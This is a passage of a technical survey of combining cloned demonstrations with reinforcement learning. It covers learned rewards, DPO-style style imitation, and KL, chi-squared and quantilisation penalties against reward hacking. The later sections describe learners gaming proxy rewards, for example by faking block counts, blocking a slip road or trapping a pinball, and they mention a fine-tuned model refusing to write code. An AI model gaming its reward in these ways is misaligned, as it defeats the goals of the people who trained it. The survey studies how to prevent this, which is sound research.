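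### What cheap simulation contributes

Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already used 30 minutes of human driving in 2024, with a similar method, Human-Regularized PPO. Their simulator ran at about 2,000 steps per second, and they trained on 140 million steps in 200 scenes. In new scenes with replayed traffic, the penalty for deviating from the clone reduced collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% of trips, which was still no lower than the clone's own rate.

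The newer experiment used the same amount of human driving, about 140 times as many steps and up to 50,000 scenes. Its collision rate was 2.0% with the penalty and 2.7% without any human data. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 study controlled a randomly chosen vehicle in its tests and did not subtract reward for collisions. Still, the collision rate without human data was ten times lower in the newer study, a far larger reduction than the penalty achieved in either study. At the older simulator's speed, 20 billion steps would have taken almost four months.

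The 30-minute figure also excludes other recorded data. The maps, starting positions and destinations came from 50,000 scenes, which represent 125 hours of recorded traffic. The learner was not given the human driving in most of these scenes, but practising in a wide variety of them reduced collisions. On the 200 difficult scenes, a learner with a 30-minute clone caused collisions in 34.6% of trips after practising in only ten scenes, compared with 2.6% after practising in 50,000. Someone repeating the experiment in another country could record half an hour of driving in an afternoon, but would still need tens of thousands of local scenes.

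It is less clear how much self-play itself contributes. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars among replayed human traffic. These cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of trips in that traffic, fewer than the self-play cars did, but in 0.8–1.2% of trips among copies of themselves. They may have learned to rely on other traffic not reacting to them. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among a mixture of simulated drivers, and found no consistent advantage for self-play even though self-play ran for twice as many updates.

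### What a clear reward contributes

A simulator can detect when a car crashes, leaves the road or arrives without human judgement. A reward based on these events alone already produced a score of 0.967, so the demonstrations could do little to improve trip completion and mainly affected how the learner drove.

Chang and colleagues tested whether a better reference policy could replace part of the reward. Their method, SPACeR, uses a fine-tuned version of SMART as its reference policy. That model was trained on the full Waymo dataset and receives the whole scene as input, while the learner receives only its surroundings. SPACeR penalises the learner for diverging from the reference policy and can also reward it for actions to which the reference policy gives high probability. After a billion steps of self-play, realism was 0.741, compared with 0.710 without a reference policy.

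They also compared SPACeR with Human-Regularized PPO, which reached 0.716. The cloned policy in this comparison was trained on Waymo's training set rather than on half an hour of driving, so the small improvement over 0.710 does not contradict Cornelisse and colleagues' larger one. The set-ups also differ in other ways, including the simulator and the length of training.

A learner trained with a much smaller reference model scored 0.732 for realism, although the reference model itself scored only 0.636. This fits the finding that a learner can surpass a weak clone. But Chang and colleagues varied the size of the reference model, not the amount of driving data it was trained on, so they did not test how little data is enough.

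With their full-size reference policy, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching the destination without losing realism. The reference policy already moves through traffic as a human driver would, so the learner did not need a separate reward for making progress. They kept the penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky asked in 2024 whether a KL penalty can make up for missing parts of a reward. SPACeR suggests that it sometimes can, at least when the reference policy has learned from a very large dataset. A clone trained on half an hour of driving is much less reliable for this purpose, because it fails to complete almost two-thirds of its trips cleanly and the learner depends on the reward to correct the clone's mistakes.

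## How is the cloned policy used when the reward must be learned?

A simulator can detect a crash, but not whether a robot arm put a block down gently or whether an email sounds like its supposed author. People can often judge such things even when they can't write down a rule for them, or even do the task themselves, so engineers can estimate the reward from people's judgements. The cloned policy produces the behaviour that people judge, and engineers usually keep it as the reference policy when training begins.

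### Learning a reward from comparisons

Usually a person watches two runs and picks the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, links these choices to rewards. If r(τ) is the total reward of run τ, the probability that the person prefers run τ₁ to run τ₀ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The person picks each of two equally good runs half the time. If one run's reward is higher by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. To estimate the reward, one reverses this calculation and finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a person compares 100 pairs in which one run put the block down gently and the other dropped it, and prefers the gentle run 88 times. The estimated gap in reward is then log(88/12), or about 2.

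Choices reveal only differences in reward, so adding 3 to every run's reward would change none of the predictions. The more consistently the person chooses, the larger the estimated differences. Someone who prefers the gentle run 98 times out of 100 produces an estimated gap of 3.9, and a penalty with the same λ then restrains the learner only about half as much. Very large gaps are hard to measure because the person makes the same choice nearly every time, whether the gap is 5 or 10.

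In long tasks, people often compare short clips instead of whole runs. A neural network then learns a reward for each step, so that the total reward of each clip predicts which one people choose. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) puts the human labour for 5,000 comparisons at roughly five hours.

### What the cloned policy contributes

Comparing two runs provides little information about the reward if both fail completely. If an untrained arm never touches the block, the person has no basis for preferring one run to the other. A cloned policy reaches the block in many of its runs, so the person can compare how the arm grips and releases it.

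The cloned policy also determines where the estimated reward is reliable. Suppose it generates 100 pairs of runs and moves left over the block in 20% of them. In about 32 of the pairs, one run moves left and the other doesn't, so the choices contain some evidence about moving left. If the cloned policy moves left in only one run in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that no pair shows this difference. Without such a pair, the estimated reward for moving left depends on how the network extrapolates.

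The penalty for leaving the cloned policy is largest for actions that policy rarely takes. The penalty for always moving left is 1.6λ if the cloned policy moves left 20% of the time, and 6.9λ if it does so once in a thousand times. The learner therefore needs a much higher estimated reward before it takes an action whose reward was estimated from little data. Other methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons often use *pessimism*, deliberately lowering the estimated reward where data are scarce. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses the penalty instead, which is easier to compute.

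In chatbot training, the supervised fine-tuned model takes the place of the cloned policy. It generates the answers that people compare, and later serves as the reference policy. The formula for the best penalised policy in a one-step task applies if a whole answer counts as a single action.

However, the datasets are much larger than a handful of demonstrations. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) put fine-tuning datasets at around 1,000 examples and reward-learning datasets at thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

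### Early experiments on Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined cloning with a learned reward on nine video games. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The learner first trained on these recordings using DQfD's margin loss, then played the game while annotators compared up to 6,800 pairs of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that judged clips by the game's score, which the learner had no access to.

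In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress from comparisons alone. In the games where demonstrations helped, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve the results significantly, and half did about as well as the full set. A single episode is a lot of data here, averaging about 3,600 steps in Montezuma's Revenge. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the learner also beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

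Ibarz and colleagues also produced comparisons without human labellers, by pairing clips of the early policy with clips from the demonstrations and labelling the demonstration as better. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrations were of low quality.

Human annotators did clearly worse than the program in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise dying, and the learner became passive.

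In this method, annotators kept supplying new comparisons as the learner's behaviour changed, in place of a fixed reference policy. The new comparisons mattered because learners exploited rewards that annotators had stopped correcting.

### When one round of comparisons is enough

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that, under certain conditions, people can make all their comparisons before practice begins, using only runs of the cloned policy. Corollary 3 assumes that people choose according to a known formula such as the Bradley–Terry model, and that the demonstrator's loss is at most ε/15. To bring the learner within ε of the best policy, it requires the following numbers of comparisons and demonstrations, leaving out constants and logarithms:

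$$N_{\mathrm{comparisons}} \ge \frac{\zeta\, SA}{\varepsilon}, \qquad N \ge \frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon}$$

The number ζ reflects how hard it is to infer rewards from choices. It is 1 divided by the smallest slope of σ over all gaps between −H and H. Enough comparisons make the estimated reward accurate for runs like those of the cloned policy. Enough demonstrations keep the cloned policy close to the demonstrator, so the comparisons also cover what a good policy would do. With enough of both, the learner needs the same order of practice as when it is given the true reward.

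For the earlier example with 50 states, four actions and 100 steps, the formula gives 400,000 demonstrations if a loss of 5 out of 100 is acceptable. The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of up to 1 per step, gaps can reach 100, where σ is almost flat, so ζ exceeds 10⁴³. If people's choices depended instead on the gap divided by 100, ζ would be about 500 and roughly 20,000 comparisons would be enough.

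With so many demonstrations, the comparisons may not be necessary. If the demonstrator is consistent, that many demonstrations already bring the paper's bound for cloning alone, H²SA/N, down to ε, so the cloned policy is about as good as the target. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* notes that learning a reward would not improve on cloning in this case, and that the same is true if the demonstrator is optimal and one uses an imitation algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues.

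Comparisons therefore help in this theory only if the demonstrator is both inconsistent and imperfect. In that case, the guarantee for cloning alone is of order √(Hε), or about 22 in the example, compared with 5 after feedback. Most people who steer robot arms are probably inconsistent and imperfect, but they also record far fewer than 400,000 runs.

### BRIDGE: asking questions near the clone

Macuglia and colleagues' algorithm, BRIDGE, spreads the comparisons over the whole of training. It describes every run by a list of known features φ(τ), such as how often the run visited each state. The total reward is a weighted sum of these features, so learning the reward means finding the weights. The algorithm works as follows:

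1. Clone the demonstrator, and estimate from the same demonstrations how the environment responds to each action.
2. Keep only the policies whose distribution over runs is within a certain Hellinger distance of the clone's.
3. Discard those that cannot be the best, given the comparisons so far and the remaining uncertainty.
4. Choose the two remaining policies whose comparison would reduce the uncertainty most, run each of them and ask a person which run is better.
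5. Update the weights and the model of the environment, and go back to step 3.

Macuglia and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the reward lost because the policies tried along the way were worse than the best one. After T comparisons, Theorem 4.1 bounds it with high probability by

$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{N}\Big)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{N\,p_{\min}}}\right)$$

Here p_min is the smallest nonzero probability that the demonstrator visits a particular state-action pair at a given step, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. For a fixed number of comparisons T, the bound approaches zero as the number of demonstrations N grows. The factor √log(1 + T/N) falls slowly at first. With 200 comparisons, it is 1.74 for ten demonstrations, 1.55 for twenty and 0.43 for 1,000.

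Demonstrations help because policies close to the same clone behave alike, so trying the worse of two cannot lose much. If B is the largest possible length of the feature vector, the average features of two arbitrary policies can differ by up to 2B. For two policies in the set around the clone, the proof uses a limit of 4√2·B/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations. This is smaller than 2B only with more than eight demonstrations. A set of radius 1/√N would give this limit, but the radius in the paper's other main theorem is much larger.

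### The proved radius with ten demonstrations

The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and P′ over runs is

$$1-\sum_\tau \sqrt{P(\tau)\,P'(\tau)}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no run in common, so no policy can be more than 1 away from the clone. Theorem 4.2 guarantees that the set contains the demonstrator's policy with probability at least 1 − δ if its radius is

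$$\frac{c_1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{c_2}{\sqrt N}\left(1+\sqrt{H\Big(1+\frac{2c_1}{p_{\min}\sqrt N}\Big)}\right)$$

with

$$c_1=\sqrt{4S\log(2A/\delta)}, \qquad c_2=\sqrt{4S^2A\log(2NH/\delta)}$$

For a small task with ten states and four actions, ten demonstrations and δ = 0.1 give c₁ = 13.2, so c₁/√N alone is about 4.2. Every policy is within 1 of the clone, so the set excludes none. The rest of the formula, which covers errors in the estimated environment, is even larger. With ten-step episodes, getting the whole radius below 1 takes more than half a million demonstrations, even for the most favourable value of p_min.

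The experiments used far fewer:

| Task | Demonstrations | Steps per demonstration | Candidate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP, five connected states | 2 | 8 | all 1,024 |
| Gridworld, a 4 × 4 grid | 10 | 10 | 500,000 random ones |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 20 | 50 | noisy copies of the clone |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 30 | 100 | noisy copies of the clone |

In all four, BRIDGE had lower regret than both the cloned policy and a method that learned from comparisons without demonstrations. The researchers simulated the person's answers using the true reward.

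The radius from the proof cannot explain this success. In Gridworld, the formula gives a radius well above 1 at any confidence level, yet fewer than 50 of the 500,000 policies remained in the set. The researchers must have used a much smaller radius. For Reacher and Ant, they replaced the Hellinger distance with the ordinary distance between average features and kept the candidates whose distance was below a fixed threshold.

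In experiments on Reacher, a high value of this threshold made BRIDGE perform much like the method without demonstrations, because it excluded few policies. A very low value excluded the best policies, so BRIDGE could not find them however many comparisons it received. The best threshold depends on how far the clone is from a good policy, which an engineer with a new task and a few demonstrations doesn't know.

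Another test in Gridworld measured the share of candidates that stayed in the set as the number of demonstrations grew. "Noise" is the probability that a recorded action was replaced with a random one.

| Demonstrations | No noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 99.0% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 95.4% |

With ten demonstrations, the set barely restricted the search in this test. The main Gridworld experiment also had ten demonstrations but kept fewer than 50 policies, so the two experiments must have used a different radius or a different pool of candidates. With 20% random actions as noise, even 1,000 demonstrations hardly narrowed the search.

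On Reacher, features close to the true reward made the problem much easier, but designing them requires already knowing most of the reward. With general features, such as the average state and action, BRIDGE learned more slowly and less well, because no weighted sum of them can represent the reward's penalty for harsh movements.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that searching near the cloned policy reduces the number of comparisons needed in small tasks, but they don't show how an engineer should decide how close to that policy the search should stay.

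### Reading a reward off the cloned policy

Comparisons take people's time, and Watson and colleagues do without them. Their method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), calculates a reward from the cloned policy itself by solving the formula for the best penalised policy backwards. For a single decision, that formula makes each action's probability proportional to π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/λ). If the cloned policy is the result of such a calculation, the reward must have been

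$$r(a) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{BC}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + \text{constant}$$

The reference policy in this formula gives every action the same probability. In longer tasks, the constant becomes the value of the current state minus the discounted value of the next one. Leaving out such a term doesn't change which policy is best.

With the gripper over the block, the add-one policy gives probability 5/8 to lowering, 2/8 to moving left and 1/8 to raising. With λ = 1, dividing each probability by 1/3 and then taking the logarithm gives the rewards, which are 0.63 for lowering, −0.29 for moving left and −0.98 for raising. In a state that no demonstration reached, the add-one policy gives each action probability 1/3, so every reward is zero.

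The cloned policy receives an average reward of 0.20 in the familiar state and none in the unfamiliar one. Training with this reward therefore encourages a learner to return to familiar states after a mistake, which cloning alone does not do.

If the learner maximised this reward with the same penalty weight λ, it would only reproduce the clone. Watson and colleagues therefore use a smaller λ during practice. In the one-step example, halving λ raises the probability of lowering from 63% to 83%.

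The calculation goes wrong if the cloned policy is overconfident in unfamiliar states. If commands range from −1 to 1, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives its mean command a reward of 2.8, compared with 0.5 for a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation shrinks sharply away from the demonstrations, the learner is rewarded for going to states that the demonstrations contain no information about. The periodic final layer described earlier is meant to prevent this.

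Positive rewards cause another problem in tasks that end on success, because a learner that is rewarded at every step can collect more reward by never finishing. For such tasks, Watson and colleagues subtract an upper limit from the reward so that it is always negative, which encourages the learner to finish quickly.

CSIL could solve complex simulated control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone of that demonstration was ineffective on its own. With recordings of people operating a simulated arm, it needed up to 200 demonstrations. When the arm had to fit a nut on a peg using camera images, both the clone and CSIL failed despite many demonstrations. A weak clone can be good enough if more data would fix it, but apparently not if the network cannot learn the task from demonstrations. Watson and colleagues say they cannot yet tell in advance whether a clone will produce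 a useful reward.

The reward also contains only what was in the demonstrations. If the person gripped the block clumsily in all five recordings, clumsy grips get the highest reward. Comparisons could correct this, because the same person may well recognise a better grip when they see one.

### Ranking demonstrations above the model's own answers

Shaikh and colleagues generate comparisons automatically, much as Ibarz's group did for Atari. Their method, DITTO, trains a language model to write like a particular person who has supplied fewer than ten examples. The method assumes that this person prefers the examples to anything the model writes.

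DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the examples. The model then writes several new answers to each example's prompt. DITTO pairs each answer with the person's own text and treats the person's text as better. Seven examples with ten answers each give 70 pairs. After training on these pairs, the model writes new answers and the procedure repeats.

In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare an example with the current model's answers, and 20% compare an example with earlier versions' answers. The remaining 10% rank a later version's answer above an earlier version's, on the assumption that the model is improving.

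Training uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward network. DPO relies on the same reversed formula as CSIL, but applies it to the policy during training. It inserts λ log(π/π_ref) into the Bradley–Terry model as the reward, and the constant cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

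Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the examples more probable. This loss also makes the model's usual answers less probable, so it can suppress stock phrases that none of the examples contain.

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on seven texts by each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which of two new texts sounded more like the author. In a separate study, 16 people each supplied four emails, often by editing a draft from GPT-4, and then compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives average win rates against the other methods.

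| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | Study with 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

DITTO did best throughout, though its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant for emails and blog posts. Both models are old, and a current model may copy a style from its prompt much better than GPT-4 did. The comparison with fine-tuning is more likely to remain valid, because both methods started from the same model and used the same examples.

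DITTO's win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 45.8% when the researchers replaced the fixed reference policy with the latest version of the model in every round. They suspect overfitting. Like clipping, comparing the learner with its own previous version does not limit how far it eventually moves from its starting point. Even with a fixed reference policy, performance declined after more than six rounds.

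One of the researchers also tested how many ordinary comparisons it would take to replace the demonstrations, by writing four examples and separately judging 500 pairs of answers from the original model. Training on those 500 comparisons did not bring the model close to DITTO's result, because every answer was too unlike what the researcher wanted. Comparisons between answers from a model already fine-tuned on the four examples worked better, but 500 of them were still not enough to match DITTO. This supports using a clone to produce the behaviour that people judge, although the evidence comes from one person's preferences.

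As with the large robot models, most of the ability came from earlier training. After fine-tuning on the examples, a version of Mistral that had not already learned to follow instructions won only about one in ten comparisons against DITTO. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that a handful of demonstrations cannot teach a model both to follow instructions and to write in a certain style.

The training can also damage abilities the examples never use. After learning an author's style, models often refused to write programs, and one answer was "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers avoided this by storing the changes from DITTO's training in a small add-on to the network and switching it off for unrelated requests.

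## Does staying close to the reference policy prevent reward hacking?

Engineers usually train a learner on a *proxy reward*, which may differ from what people want. *Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward while doing worse by the true reward. Suppose a camera program gives the robot arm one point for every block it counts in the bowl, but mistakenly counts two when the gripper holds a block in front of the lens. With enough practice, an ordinary learner would hold the block up to the camera. A person operating the arm would almost never do this, so a penalty for deviating from a policy cloned from that person's demonstrations might prevent it. The penalty's protection depends partly on the clone, but assume for now that the reference policy is acceptable and seldom does anything harmful.

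### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Let q be the probability that some harmful event happens in an episode under the reference policy, p its probability under the learner, and k the KL divergence from the learner to the reference policy over whole episodes. If one records only whether the event happened, the divergence can shrink but not grow, so

$$k \;\ge\; p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\ge\; p\log\frac{1}{q} - \log 2$$

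Rearranging gives

$$p \;\le\; \frac{k+\log 2}{\log(1/q)}$$

With q one in a million and k = 2, the limit is about 19%. (Solving the first inequality exactly gives 18%.) In a 100-step task, a learner reaches a divergence of 2 by changing only a 50:50 choice to 60:40 at every step. If the learner instead uses all its divergence on the rare event, the event becomes about 180,000 times as likely. A divergence of only 0.08 is enough to raise the event's probability from one in a million to 1%.

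This is the worst case. What a penalised learner does depends on how much the harmful event pays. Suppose the cloned policy puts the block in the bowl in 5% of episodes, for one point, and holds it up to the camera once in a million episodes, for two. As before, the best penalised policy multiplies the probability of every run by exp(R/λ), but R is now the total proxy reward:

| λ | Block in the bowl | Block held up to the camera |
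|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.004% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A penalty weight of λ = 0.2 works fairly well here, but lowering it to 0.05 makes the arm hack almost every time. If the camera program gave one point both for holding up the block and for putting it in the bowl, the arm would hold it up once for every 50,000 times it put it in the bowl, whatever the value of λ, because the best penalised policy keeps the reference policy's proportions among runs with equal proxy reward. The danger therefore comes from exploits that score higher than honest success.

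### Quantilisation

A KL limit applies to an average, which can stay small even when one rare behaviour becomes far more likely. *Quantilisation* limits how much more likely each behaviour can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for goals that leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

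A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's possible runs by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction f. Runs in that fraction become 1/f times as likely and all others become impossible, so an event with probability q under the reference policy has probability at most q/f under the quantiliser. With f = 1%, a one-in-a-million event happens in at most one in 10,000 episodes on average. This quantiliser's KL divergence from the reference policy is log 100, or about 4.6, but a KL limit of 4.6 alone would allow the same event in up to 38% of episodes.

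In the camera example, the 1% quantiliser puts the block in the bowl in all but one of 10,000 episodes, which is better than any row of the table. It can do this because the cloned policy already succeeds in more than 1% of episodes. If the cloned policy succeeded in one episode in a million, the quantiliser would succeed in at most one in 10,000.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee that if the harm missing from the proxy reward averages c under the reference policy, it averages at most c/f under a quantiliser that samples from the top fraction f of that policy's runs, ranked by proxy reward. The guarantee requires a limit on how much good the proxy can leave out, and it is simplest when the proxy leaves out only harm. Suppose half the demonstrator's runs bring a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden loss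 of 100. The average is zero, but if the harmful runs have the higher proxy reward, a 50% quantiliser loses 100 every time.

Carey also tested quantilisers by ranking recorded runs by proxy reward and cloning only the best ones. The three tasks had 380, 901 and 3,835 recordings:

- In Mountain Car, the proxy reward was the car's position to the right, and a reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish.
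- In Hopper, it was how far the one-legged robot leaned forward, and the learner fell over.
- In Video Pinball, it was the game's score, which the learner raised by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilisers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 1% quantiliser also did substantially better than cloning all the recordings, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than cloning in the other two tasks. One of those was Video Pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

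The best 1% of Carey's largest dataset is only 38 runs, and five recordings are too few to select a best 1% from. One could generate thousands of runs from the cloned policy and rank those, but q would then be the clone's probability of doing harm rather than the person's.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

The event calculation does not use what people know about the proxy reward, which they usually chose because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this correlation. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions of the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

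The main example is a simulated motorway where a few automated cars drive among human-like ones. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy reward is average speed. In normal traffic, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But an automated car can also raise the average speed by stopping permanently on the slip road, which prevents the cars behind it from joining the motorway and slowing the traffic there.

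Their theorem uses the *occupancy measure* μ, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. It compares two occupancy measures by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}$$

Let G be the learner's gain in average true reward over the reference policy, and G̃ its gain in proxy reward. Both are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 states that

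$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Big)$$

The proof first rescales both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference policy's states. Over those states, the proxy reward minus ρ times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, visiting the states with different frequencies can raise the average of this difference by at most the difference's standard deviation times the square root of χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in true reward.

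For example, if the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this worst-case guarantee weak. They work out the worst true reward that still has the given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy against that. Their lower bound is

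$$G \;\ge\; \rho\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde G^2}$$

which is 0.14 in the same example. In their experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw's penalty.

Neither theorem applies to a learner that does anything the reference policy never does. The correlation contains no information about such behaviour, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The theorems also don't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but their lower bound is not above zero for any policy.

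Chi-squared (χ²) divergence limits behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more tightly than KL divergence does. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in some set of states and the χ² divergence is at most 2, the learner can spend at most about 0.14% of its time there.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Most of the penalties described so far compare action probabilities state by state. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this comparison can miss harm. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that always gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy looks almost the same at every step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

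There is a proof that no penalty of a very general kind, based on the average divergence between action probabilities, can guarantee that the learner does at least as well as the reference policy. In the counterexample, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one it cannot leave, and the learner doubles that chance. If the chance goes from 1% to 2%, the KL divergence is only 0.004 per step, but the learner spends much more of its time in the bad state.

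This is consistent with the limit on event probabilities, which also starts from action probabilities but depends on the divergence summed over an episode, not the average per step. Suppose the learner's mean insulin dose is lower than the reference policy's by a fifth of a standard deviation. The divergence is only 0.02 per step, but an episode of the glucose simulation has 5,760 steps, so the sum is 115. The limit on p is then far above 1 and excludes nothing. In a ten-step task, the sum would be 0.2 and the limit would still be useful.

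For chatbots, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the sum of the KL divergences between action probabilities, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of words leads to it.

Occupancy measures are harder to compare because nobody can compute them exactly for a large task. In a method called ORPO, Laidlaw and colleagues run both policies, train a second network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference policy's, and convert the network's output into an estimate of μ_π/μ_ref. They then subtract a multiple of this ratio from the reward.

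### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose, they used a pandemic simulation whose proxy reward omits the political damage lockdowns cause, a chatbot with a weak reward model, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot has to water tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

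| Environment | Source of the reference policy | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | cloned from a standard model of human driving | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Glucose | cloned from an automatic insulin controller | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic | cloned from real and hand-written government strategies | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
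| Chatbot | fine-tuned on example answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | trained on the true reward, plus 10% random actions | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the learner did far worse than the reference policy in every environment. In the three environments with a cloned policy, training also started from that policy, so starting from a cloned policy was not enough to prevent reward hacking. The action-level KL penalty did prevent it, but in the glucose and pandemic simulations the learner did practically no better than the reference policy. With the occupancy penalty, the learner improved on the reference policy in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ.

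In the chatbot experiment, the penalties differ only in whether they use KL or χ² divergence. The median win rates are close, but one of the five training runs with the KL penalty ended in reward hacking, winning only 12% of comparisons with the reference policy. With the χ² penalty, all five runs won between 52% and 54%.

These figures are for the best λ in each case, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. An engineer with only a proxy cannot do this. In traffic, the χ² occupancy penalty scored −1.15 with the best λ but −54.35 with a quarter of that value. A larger λ was not always safer, since the largest one tried in the glucose simulation scored −113.3, clearly worse than the reference policy. The theorem does not predict this, so the cause may be errors in the estimated occupancy ratio or unstable training.

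### When the reference policy is weak

The cloned arm that succeeds in 5% of episodes does no harm, but it performs too poorly for anyone to want a learner to stay near it. Raising its success rate to 95% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.65. By the exact event calculation, that much divergence would also allow the learner to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 23%. If the clone already succeeded 80% of the time, reaching 95% would take a divergence of only 0.09, which limits the same event to about 1%. Limiting divergence therefore protects least when the clone needs the most improvement, as it often does after a handful of demonstrations.

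*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) makes this objection to the whole approach. It uses the same traffic, glucose, pandemic and tomato simulations, and describes the traffic and glucose reference policies as cloned from a few demonstrations. The tomato reference policy had learned to water only some of the plants.

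PBRR uses the reference policy for comparison instead of keeping the learner near it. It trains a policy on the current proxy reward, pairs that policy's runs with the reference policy's runs, and collects preferences about which run in each pair is better. It then learns a correction to add to the proxy reward. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the training objective favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the better run's, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that were too high.

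PBRR outperformed the reference policy in all four simulations, and did better than training on the original proxy reward with the best of Laidlaw's penalties. It kept its advantage over other methods even when the reference policy was a random network. A bad policy can evidently still be useful as a contrast, although a learner that stays close to it will also perform badly. Unlike a penalty, PBRR needs people to compare runs, though in these experiments the researchers used the true reward to simulate those comparisons. In the glucose simulation, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

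### When no penalty weight works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether a suitable λ exists. In each of four grid worlds, they took three already trained policies: a safe one trained where hacking was impossible, one that hacked, and a good one trained on the true reward. With the safe policy as the reference, they looked for a λ that gives the good policy a higher penalised proxy reward than the other two.

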